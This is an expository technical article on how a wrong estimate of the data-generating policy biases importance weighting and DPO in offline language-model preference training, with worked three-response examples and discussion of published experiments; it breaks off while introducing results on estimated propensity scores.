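# Bias from estimated behaviour policies in offline language model alignment

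## The reference model and the process that generated the data

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on existing comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person or another model preferred. The model being trained learns from these responses, which often came from some other model, instead of generating new ones. This keeps costs low but creates a statistical problem. The data show how people judged the responses that an earlier process produced, whereas the developer wants to know how they would judge the responses of the model being trained.

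Closing that gap requires knowing how likely the process that generated the data was to produce each response. Developers often don't know this, so they estimate it with the probability that a fixed reference model gives the response, and this estimate is sometimes poor.

### Policies, preferences and the penalty

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers call π a policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a context, takes one action (here, the whole response) and receives one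 reward.

Three policies need separate symbols. The target policy π is the model that someone wants to evaluate or train. The behaviour policy b is the process that generated the responses in the dataset, whether that was one model, several models or a person. The estimate b̂ replaces b in formulas and is usually the reference model.

To get from labels to something a model can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends on the difference in rewards:

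P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A response with reward 0.8 thus beats one with reward 0.2 about 65% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Real judges may not behave like this. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write that the assumption probably fails on real preference data, partly for this reason.

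Training then looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to a reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ref), with y drawn from π.

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under the reference. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from this objective and derives a loss (DPO) that is computed directly on the comparisons and needs no separate reward model.

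### Three jobs for one model

In the standard pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good examples of the task (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The SFT model then generates both responses in every preference pair. It is also the reference model in the KL penalty. Methods that reweight the data also use its probabilities in the denominator of the importance weights.

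It is easy to read these as one requirement, namely that the reference model be "right". They aren't one requirement. The sampler and the denominator have to agree because of a cancellation. Weight each logged response by π/b, and the average over data drawn from b becomes an average over π:

Σ b(y | x) · [π(y | x) / b(y | x)] · r(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y).

In the expected value of the importance-weighted reward, b cancels only if the denominator of the weight is the policy that generated the data. If the denominator is an estimate b̂ instead, the expected value is Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · [b(y | x) / b̂(y | x)], so each response is weighted too heavily or too lightly by a factor of b/b̂.

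The anchor plays no part in that cancellation, so a developer may penalise distance from any model. Changing the anchor changes which policy is best under the objective, and the new anchor may be a bad choice, but it doesn't make an estimate wrong, because the KL term is an average over samples from π and does not involve b.

There is still a practical reason to keep the reference model close to the data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose makes sense only if the reference model resembles the policy that generated those training outputs. Tajwar and colleagues accordingly treat overlap between the preference data and the reference model as a separate condition from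 whether high-reward responses are likely under the reference model. In one synthetic test, they truncated 95% of the responses at random lengths and drew the other 5% from the ordinary SFT model. The objective was as well defined as before, but training on fresh samples from the current policy gained more over training on stale samples than it had when the data and reference model overlapped well.

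*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampler's role in terms of causal inference. The prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment and the label is the outcome. The historical policy that chose the treatments is a nuisance component, a quantity of no interest in itself that the analyst must estimate to adjust for bias. Errors in that estimate can carry over into the final answer. Econometricians call its counterpart the propensity score, the probability of receiving a treatment given the covariates.

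### Where the responses come from

Few datasets in use fit the assumption that one known model wrote both responses. For example, the TL;DR summarization data, which much later work on preference training uses, came from many sources. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts while their models kept changing, and they acknowledge that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from". The sources include the posters' own summaries, several generations of supervised models, policies trained by reinforcement learning, and best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, with N from 8 to 512.

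Their published counts show roughly where the compared summaries came from. Of the 64,709 comparisons used for the final reward models, 28,242 (44%) include a human-written summary, for which no model's probability is the true one. About 58% pair summaries from two different sources. Only 1,051 (under 2%) compare two samples from the final 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, the case that the textbook pipeline describes.

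The size of the mismatch varies widely between sources. Another 4,037 comparisons pair two samples from a single reinforcement-learned policy whose KL divergence from its supervised starting point was 19.0. On a geometric average, this policy's summaries are therefore e^19, or roughly 180 million, times as likely under the policy itself as under the supervised model. Using the supervised model in the denominator for those records makes the weights too large by that factor.

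Filtering adds a separate error. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned their supervised models only on posts whose human summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) built an open reproduction of the pipeline and found that, with their tokenizer, the summaries for supervised training have at most 53 tokens, while responses in the preference data have up to 169. A model trained only on short summaries should give very little probability to a long one, so b̂ falls far below b on those records. Xu and colleagues use TL;DR as their example of a misspecified reference because the SFT model they took from the open-source project CleanRL was trained on a filtered subset of the data. Misspecification here means that the model does not approach the truth however much data it gets, so more summaries filtered the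 same way would not help.

The mixture also differs between parts of the dataset. Huang and colleagues count 47 distinct pairs of policies in the training split and 241 in the validation split. A reference model that matched the training mixture would therefore not match the validation mixture.

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data have a tidier history, but no single sampler either. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide them into three tranches:

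- a base set of 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, from one 52-billion-parameter model
- 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons from rejection sampling, in which a preference model selects among drafts of that same model, usually 16 of them
- 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from a succession of models trained with human feedback and updated about weekly for five weeks

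One fixed model accounts for about 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. Selecting the best of 16 drafts can substantially change the distribution of responses. If the best response to a prompt has probability 0.05 under the underlying model, and the preference model ranks it highest, it appears among the 16 drafts and wins with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The underlying model's weights are unchanged, but its probability for that response is now about eleven times too low. The two responses shown to a crowdworker could also come from different models. Xu and colleagues, who later needed a reference model for this dataset, could not get the original SFT model and trained their own.

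Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) deliberately mixed models in *UltraFeedback* to get varied responses. For each of 63,967 instructions, they drew four different models at random from a pool of 17, and they added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt for every completion. The behaviour policy is therefore an average over 17 models and many hidden system prompts, and an outsider cannot compute it because the pool includes GPT-4 and Bard.

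If the reference is one of the 17 models and we ignore the system prompts, b is at least a seventeenth of b̂ everywhere, so b̂ can overstate b by a factor of 17 at most. But b̂ can understate b without limit, because another model in the pool may favour a response that the reference almost never gives, and understatement inflates the weights. Because the four models are always different, the two responses in a pair are not independent draws from any distribution, although Xu and colleagues assume they are when they set up the problem.

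Knowing which model wrote each response is not enough to determine b, because sampling software usually changes the model's probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly, and top-p truncation removes the unlikely tail. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-N drafts at temperature 0.7. Huang and colleagues list the fields in the released data, which include the name of the sampling policy for each summary but not its temperature or the probability it assigned. Bai and colleagues dropped top-p sampling from their comparisons between models after using it in earlier work.

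Developers have not moved back towards sampling from the reference. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts used in the preference stage of the open reasoning model of the same name. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response to each prompt, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Neither is the model being trained. Each response is labelled according to which model wrote it, so the preferred and rejected responses have different behaviour policies by design. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines this kind of data, in which a fixed pair of models generates the responses. Training on an existing preference mixture raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average score across seven benchmarks by 3.18 points, while training on three single-pair versions raised it by between 0.15 and 1.32 points. This is decent evidence that the sampler affects the outcome,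 but it doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong reference, since the content of the responses changed too.

The narrowest mismatch covered here occurs within a single model. In *Olmo 3*, the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities from the same weights, and the later reinforcement learning stage corrects for the difference.

### Estimating a policy's value from logged responses

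Suppose for simplicity that the log contains n responses y₁, …, yₙ, each with a numerical reward, and that we want to estimate the value of π, which is the average reward it would earn. The formulas differ slightly for preference labels, but the denominator has the same role.

Importance weighting averages the rewards after multiplying each by its weight wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / b(yᵢ | xᵢ):

(1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ.

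The importance-weighted estimate is unbiased if it uses the true behaviour policy b and there is overlap, meaning that b gives enough probability to every response that π may produce. Where b is small and π is not, a few records get very large weights and the estimate varies widely between samples.

The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights in place of n:

Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The result is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it always stays within their range. Even with the true b, it has a small bias that vanishes as the log grows.

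The direct method uses no importance weights. The analyst fits a model of the reward, draws responses from π and averages the predicted rewards. The formula doesn't include the behaviour policy, so an error in b̂ doesn't affect the estimate, but any error in the reward model does. Xu and colleagues describe both the direct method and importance weighting for preference data, where a model of the preference probability replaces the reward model. Doubly robust estimators combine the direct method with importance weighting.

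Weight clipping replaces any weight outside a chosen range with the nearest limit of that range. With a cap of 5, for example, a weight of 10 becomes 5. Xu and colleagues clip in their training runs to avoid extremely large ratios, and the correction in *Olmo 3* also has a cap. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

### Three responses and a wrong denominator

A small example shows how a modest error in b̂ can cause a large error in the estimate. One prompt has three possible responses. The reference model estimates the behaviour policy's probabilities to within 0.1, and the target policy assigns the highest probability to the response that the behaviour policy rarely gave.

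| Response | b | b̂ | π | Reward | π/b | π/b̂ | True contribution | Contribution with b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | | 0.590 | 1.014 |

The true value of π is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.59. Weighting with b̂ gives an expected estimate of 1.014, which no policy could achieve because the best response is worth only 0.8.

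Response C contributes 0.40 of the total error of 0.424. The estimate multiplies each response's true contribution by b/b̂, which is 0.86 for A, 1.2 for B and 2 for C. The error depends on this ratio rather than on the absolute error in b̂, which is larger for A (0.10) than for C (0.05). C's true probability is only 10%, so underestimating it by five percentage points doubles its weight. C also has the highest reward and half of π's probability. If the weight on C alone were correct, the estimate would be 0.614.

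More data will not make the estimate unstable, so instability will not alert the analyst to the problem. With 10,000 logged responses, the estimate of 1.014 has a standard error of about 0.023 and would look precise despite being impossible.

Self-normalising reduces the estimate to 0.662. The average weight under b̂ is 1.531 instead of 1, and dividing by it removes the error common to all the weights but leaves their relative errors. In effect, the estimator now gives the value of a different policy, with probabilities of about 0.11, 0.24 and 0.65 for A, B and C, instead of π's 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The estimate is closer to the true value, but the remaining error is harder to notice because 0.662 is a possible value.

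Sampling temperature alone could explain the difference between b̂ and b. If each response is a single token, sampling from b̂ at temperature 1.5 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to two decimals, which match b. A developer who had the exact model that generated the data but did not know the temperature would make this mistake. A temperature below 1 reverses the sign of the error. At 0.7, C would appear less than 2% of the time, and weighting with b̂ would give an estimate of about 0.30, half the true value. Top-p truncation at 0.9 would remove C from the data entirely and leave an estimate of 0.20. Correct weights would not fix this failure of overlap, because A and B together contribute only 0.19 to the true value and the data contain no examples of C to reweight.

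The estimate b̂ also depends on which responses the analyst fits it to. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit a reference to the preferred responses only. Xu and colleagues instead fit theirs to both responses in each pair if they have no suitable model to start from. Preferred responses may be a sensible choice when the reference is used as an anchor, but a model fitted to them is the wrong denominator for importance weights, because winners are not a random sample of the behaviour policy's responses. In the example, if pairs are drawn from b and labelled under the Bradley-Terry model, the winner is A, B or C with probability of about 0.556, 0.322 and 0.122 respectively. A model that matched this distribution exactly would overstate how often b produced C, and importance weighting with it would converge to 0.511.

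## Direct preference optimization with the wrong reference model

In the three-response example, importance weighting failed because it divided by b̂ to compute weights. DPO also divides by the reference model's probability, but it takes the logarithm of the ratio and never multiplies a record by it. A wrong reference therefore has a milder effect under ideal conditions. It changes which policy the training aims for. These conditions are strong, and when they fail, the result also depends on the behaviour policy.

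### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. For a reference model ref, the objective from the previous section is Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y))]. Now define the policy

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The policy π* multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

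Computing π* directly is hopeless, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by using the equation for the reward. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z cancels in that difference. Putting the model in training, π, in the place of π* gives a predicted probability for every comparison. Maximising the likelihood of the labels then means minimising the average of

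−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/ref(y_l)) ),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This is the DPO loss, and β log(π/ref) is the model's implicit reward.

The loss contains no importance weight. Every record counts once in the average, however likely the behaviour policy was to produce it. The wording of the original paper can obscure this, because Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO has a "dynamic, per-example importance weight". They mean a factor in the gradient, which for one pair is

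−β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)],

with r̂ for the implicit reward. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is near 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and near 0 when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. It concentrates training on mistakes, and a version without it could make the model degenerate. It has nothing to do with π/b.

### An offset in log-probabilities

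The expression inside σ can also be written as

β · { [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − [log ref(y_w) − log ref(y_l)] }.

The second bracket is a known, fixed number for each pair, which statisticians call an offset. Using b̂ instead of b changes the offset by log(b̂/b) at the preferred response minus log(b̂/b) at the rejected one. A policy that can take any probabilities cancels this change by shifting its log-probabilities by log(b̂/b), up to a constant, so its predicted preferences do not change.

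With full overlap, a correct Bradley-Terry model and an unrestricted policy class, the optimum is proportional to b̂ · exp(r/β) whatever process sampled the pairs. For any one pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. The last two conditions let a single policy achieve this for all pairs at once, so changing how often each pair appears only reweights terms that are already at their minimum.

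The table continues the three-response example, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and pairs drawn from b. It gives the DPO optimum when the reference is b, when it is the mistaken b̂, and when it matches the distribution of preferred responses.

| Reference | β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.3 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.519 |
| b̂ | 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.443 |
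| Preferred responses | 0.3 | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.386 | 0.544 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.859 | 0.754 |
| b̂ | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.779 | 0.726 |
| Preferred responses | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.115 | 0.875 | 0.760 |

At β = 0.3, the policy trained with b favours B, while the one trained with b̂ narrowly favours A, the worst response. At β = 0.1, both strongly favour C. Using b̂ multiplies the odds of C against A by 3/7 at either β, but the factor exp(r/β) grows as β falls, and at β = 0.1 it far outweighs this offset. In units of reward, the offset between C and A is 0.25 at β = 0.3 and 0.08 at β = 0.1, compared with a true difference of 0.6.

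The error is also in the opposite direction. Importance weighting with b̂ gave C too much weight, whereas DPO gives it too little probability, because a low reference probability lowers the probability under the learned policy.

Real offsets can be much larger. For one policy behind the TL;DR data, the average factor is e^19. At β = 0.1, an offset of 19 equals 1.9 units of reward. A response penalized by that much would have to win about 87% of its comparisons against an unpenalized response to make up the difference.

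This counts as bias if the developer chose b̂ as an estimate of b, but not if they chose it as an anchor. When b̂ is meant as an estimate, the trained policy differs from the intended one, and collecting more comparisons won't correct the difference.

### A reference fitted to preferred responses

When the supervised model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit the reference to the preferred responses only, to reduce the distribution shift between the reference and that model. In the example, such a reference would match the distribution of winners, (0.556, 0.322, 0.122).

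A response y is the winner with probability b(y) times twice the chance that y beats a second draw from b. A reference model that fits the winners perfectly therefore already contains some of the preference signal, and DPO uses the same labels again when it reweights that model by exp(r/β). In the example, this raises the expected reward at β = 0.3 slightly, from 0.519 to 0.544.

Each comparison has one winner among two responses, so a response's share of the winners is at most twice its share of all responses. A reference that matched the winners exactly could therefore overstate b by at most a factor of two, a difference of 0.07 units of reward at β = 0.1. It could understate b without limit for responses that almost always lose, but giving bad responses too low a reference probability does little harm. This problem is small compared with a factor of e^19, and I expect a real model's imperfect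 fit to long responses to matter more.

Rafailov and colleagues followed their own advice on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model, on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried that improved on the dataset's preferred responses, and it did about as well as picking the best of 128 samples. They didn't compare this with training against a reference fitted to both preferred and rejected responses, so the experiment shows that the advice is workable but not how much performance is lost by following it.

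The DPO paper's summarization experiment also had a mismatched reference model. It used a supervised model from the open-source TRLX project, and the paper described the TL;DR preferences as coming from a different but similarly trained model. The published counts show that the preference data came from a far more varied mixture of sources. DPO still beat the human reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, so a mismatched reference model doesn't stop DPO from working.

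### Missing responses and labels that break Bradley-Terry

If top-p truncation removes C from the example's data, the loss determines only the ratio of A to B, so a policy that gives C no probability can have exactly the same loss as one that gives it 99%. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about training, that a gradient step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a good response that the sampling process can't produce. In a real network, responses share parameters, so training does change that probability, but no comparison in the data controls the change.

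The labels can also violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. Pan and colleagues derive the optimum without that assumption, for preferred and rejected responses drawn independently from two distributions, p_w and p_l:

π(y) ∝ ref(y) · [p_w(y) / p_l(y)]^(1/β).

Here the sampling distributions appear directly in the answer and in effect act as the reward. The formula fits data like that of *Olmo 3*, where a larger model generates the preferred responses and a smaller model generates the rejected ones. With standard DPO at β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as likely under the larger model as under the smaller one would gain a factor of 1,024, whether or not a judge preferred it.

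### When the policy class is restricted

Even clean Bradley-Terry labels and full overlap don't make the sampler irrelevant if the model can't represent every policy. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't set each probability separately. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO with unlimited data finds the policy in the class that minimises

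Σ n(y, y′) · KL( P_true(y beats y′) ‖ P_π(y beats y′) ).

The sum runs over pairs, P_π is the preference probability that the implicit rewards predict, and n(y, y′) is the number of times the pair was collected. DPO projects the true reward function onto the available set by picking the closest one, and the pair counts determine what "closest" means. The counts matter only when no policy in the class fits every pair, in which case they determine how the errors are distributed across pairs. For independent draws from b, the expected count of a pair is proportional to b(y) · b(y′), so b still affects the result through the counts.

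The counterexample has three responses, D, E and F, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability one third. If nearly all comparisons are between D and F, D wins 73% of the time, and the model can fit this only by raising θ. Raising θ lowers the probability of E, the best response, and reduces the expected reward below that of the untrained reference. If most comparisons are between D and E, training lowers θ instead, which makes E more likely.

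To relate these counts to a behaviour policy, suppose that b gives E probability p and splits the rest evenly between D and F. When β is large, as Gopalan and colleagues assume, θ moves the wrong way if p is below about 12%. Sampling from the reference, where p is one third, moves it the right way. So in this case the failure occurs only if the sampler differs from the reference, as it usually does with public preference data.

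Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model first, would have raised the expected reward here with any of these counts, assuming the reward model was exact. A restricted reward model would have its own projection problem.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. A penalty restricts δ to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. In the counterexample, only reward differences matter, so the rewards can be written as (1, 2, 0), which equals (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0). The model can produce the first vector by lowering θ. The second raises D and E equally, which gives no reason to change θ, so δ can supply it. Every comparison then fits exactly, and the pair counts no longer affect the result.

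The penalty in AuxDPO involves an average over responses from the reference model, which AuxDPO estimates from the responses in the dataset. This is right if the reference model generated those responses, but if another model did, the penalty again depends on the behaviour policy.

The reported gains are large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training data from the test's own domain, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. None of these runs varied the pair counts while holding the responses' content fixed, so they are stronger evidence for the method than for the diagnosis. AuxDPO also did well on UltraFeedback even though its penalty was estimated on the wrong distribution, since that dataset's responses come from a pool of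 17 models.

### An error bound with a reference term

Xu and colleagues approach the problem through a bound on how far DPO's expected reward can fall short of the best possible, without counting the KL penalty. Their equation 15 puts the shortfall at

O( exp(−c/β) + (1/β) · √(v/n) + ‖b̂/b − 1‖ ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and c is the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best responses. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, the first two terms vanish as the data grow, but the third, an average relative error of the reference, remains. They add that a constant gap between the specified and true references leaves DPO with a constant shortfall.

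The three-response example seems to contradict this. With b̂ as the reference, the relative error is about 0.36 at every β, yet the shortfall from the best possible reward of 0.8 falls towards zero as β decreases, from 0.357 at β = 0.3 to 0.074 at β = 0.1 and 0.004 at β = 0.05.

The realizability assumption behind the bound explains the difference, though this is an inference from the proof and not something Xu and colleagues state. They assume that some policy in the class expresses the true reward relative to the true reference, so the class contains a policy proportional to b · exp(r/β). When b̂ is in the loss, DPO instead needs a policy proportional to b̂ · exp(r/β), which the assumption doesn't guarantee. An unrestricted class contains both policies, so the learned policy absorbs the offset and there is no distortion for the reference term to bound. A restricted class may lack the second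 policy, and DPO then fits a distorted reward. The proof bounds this distortion by β times the reference error, then divides by β to convert rewards into probabilities, which leaves a term that doesn't shrink with β.

So the bound and the projection result describe related problems that arise when the policy class can't make the adjustments the wrong reference requires. The bound is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because it requires both b and b̂ to exceed some positive constant for every response, and the hidden factors include the inverse of that constant, which is enormous for all but very short texts.

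### Experiments that swap the reference

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested the choice of reference model on two supervised models with 7 billion parameters, Tulu 2 and one based on Mistral. They trained both on UltraFeedback and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as a judge to compute a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's own answers.

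The first experiments kept each model's own starting point as the reference and varied β. The Mistral model's score rose from 7.57 before training to 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at β = 0.005. Tulu 2 peaked at 10.46 with β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. The example predicts the benefit of a lower β, since the offset then has less effect. It doesn't predict the collapse at 0.005, because it has only three responses with perfectly known preferences, so the model has nothing to overfit and no unseen text to drift towards.

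Their ranking figures show the offset. Before training, the Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO at β = 0.1, its implicit rewards ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. The model had learned the preferences relative to its reference without overcoming the reference's own ordering. At β = 0.01, the probabilities ranked 60.5% correctly. Length may partly explain the low starting figure, since longer responses usually have lower total probability.

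Liu and colleagues also removed the reference, which amounts to giving every text the same reference probability. In the three-response example, this would raise the expected reward to 0.673 at β = 0.3, because all three responses are sensible. But hardly any possible strings are sensible, and no dataset compares the others. Without a reference, the Mistral model scored 12.84 and its answers averaged 745 tokens, about twice the length after ordinary DPO.

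The next experiments used two stronger models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on the same benchmark. The table shows the best result for each combination, with the β that produced it.

| Model in training | Before training | Own starting point as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
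| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

A stronger reference from the same family helped the Mistral model a lot, but one from a different family left Tulu 2 below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained. The Llama result for Tulu 2 fits this only loosely, and an advantage of 0.7 points on 804 prompts could be noise.

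None of the four reference models belonged to the pool that wrote UltraFeedback's responses, so all of them are wrong as estimates of b, and the differences in the table reflect their quality as anchors. The best β was 1, which also supports this reading because it keeps the optimum close to the reference. The Mistral model scored within 0.3 points of its reference and may largely have learned to imitate that better model. A developer who wanted an accurate estimate of the sampler would have had no reason to choose that reference.

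### Replacing the reference margin

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) change the offset itself in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* because of the gap between implicit rewards and actual probabilities. They call log ref(y_w) − log ref(y_l) the reference margin. It is negative when the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. If the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1, at β = 1, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but by less than the reference does. The factor in DPO's gradient has already dropped to 0.12, an effect they call premature satisfaction.

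HyPO replaces the reference margin with max(0, margin). In the same pair, the factor becomes 0.73, so training keeps raising the policy's margin. Pairs with a positive reference margin are unchanged. About 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs had a negative margin even under a Llama 3 8B reference that had already been through preference training, so the change affects a lot of data.

In the cleanest test, DPO and HyPO started from the same supervised Llama 3 8B model and used the same data and settings. The HyPO policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO policy. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. The headline result, a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO, came from a version of HyPO that also had a better reference model and an extra required margin of 10. In the ablation on Llama 3 models, this full version beat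 DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points. Replacing the margin alone therefore seems to account for a little over half of the gain.

Yuan and colleagues describe the change as removing a bias in the reference signal. It does help, but it isn't a better estimate of b. The offset for a pair now depends on which response won, and no reference model could produce such offsets. In the three-response example with b̂ and β = 0.3, the best log-odds for each pair on its own are −0.57 for A against B, −0.33 for B against C and −1.14 for A against C. The first two add up to −0.90 rather than −1.14, so no policy satisfies all three. For plain DPO the figures are 0.03, 0.61 and 0.64, which do add up. HyPO must compromise between pairs according to how often each appears, so even in the ideal case its optimum depends on b, while DPO's does not. HyPO also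 pushes hard on wrongly labelled pairs in which the reference had the order right, a weakness that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Responses from another model

Many researchers treat the source of DPO's data as unimportant. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists as an advantage that DPO "does not rely on how the samples are generated", which makes it attractive when another model wrote the responses. This is true of the loss, which one can compute without knowing b. It is also true of the optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy class is unrestricted and the data cover everything, but real training meets none of these conditions fully.

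Their own results show how much the source of the responses can matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on responses it had generated before training, and compared this with runs that updated the generating model during training. Accuracy on the Math500 test was 47.4% before training, 53.7% with the fixed responses and 58.9% when they updated the generator every 100 steps. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.3% before training, 53.2% with the fixed responses and 83.1% when they updated the generator at every step.

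A wrong reference can't explain this gap. In the fixed-response runs, the model that generated the responses was also the reference, and it sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so its probabilities for each draft were the true ones. Lanchantin and colleagues then selected pairs from these drafts, for example the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, but they did the same in the refreshed runs. Some refreshed runs may also have benefited from updating the reference along with the generator. The runs differed mainly in which responses were available to compare, and a more accurate b̂ would not have added the missing responses.

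## When an estimated propensity score beats the true one

In the three-response example, a reference model that differed from the behaviour policy by five percentage points on one response raised the estimated value from 0.59 to 1.014. Dividing by the true b removes this bias. But *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) proves that dividing by a flexible estimate of the propensity score gives the most precise answer the data allow, and that dividing by the true score generally does not.

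Xu and colleagues warn that many alignment algorithms are highly sensitive to a misspecified reference policy. Their warning and the claim above are both right, despite the apparent conflict, because they concern different kinds of estimate.

### A binary covariate and a fair coin

Hirano and colleagues build intuition with a missing-data problem. An analyst wants the average of Y but sees Y only for records with T = 1. The analyst also knows a covariate X, either 0 or 1, for every record. Whether Y is visible depends on a fair coin flip, so the propensity score b(X) is 1/2 for both values of X.

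Weighting by the true score means doubling every visible Y, adding them up and dividing by the number of records N. In large samples, N times the variance of this estimate is

2·E[V(Y|X)] + V(E[Y|X]) + E[E(Y|X)²].

The first two terms add up to the efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The last term is avoidable variance, which the analyst removes by replacing 1/2 with the share of records in each group (X = 0 or X = 1) whose Y was observed.

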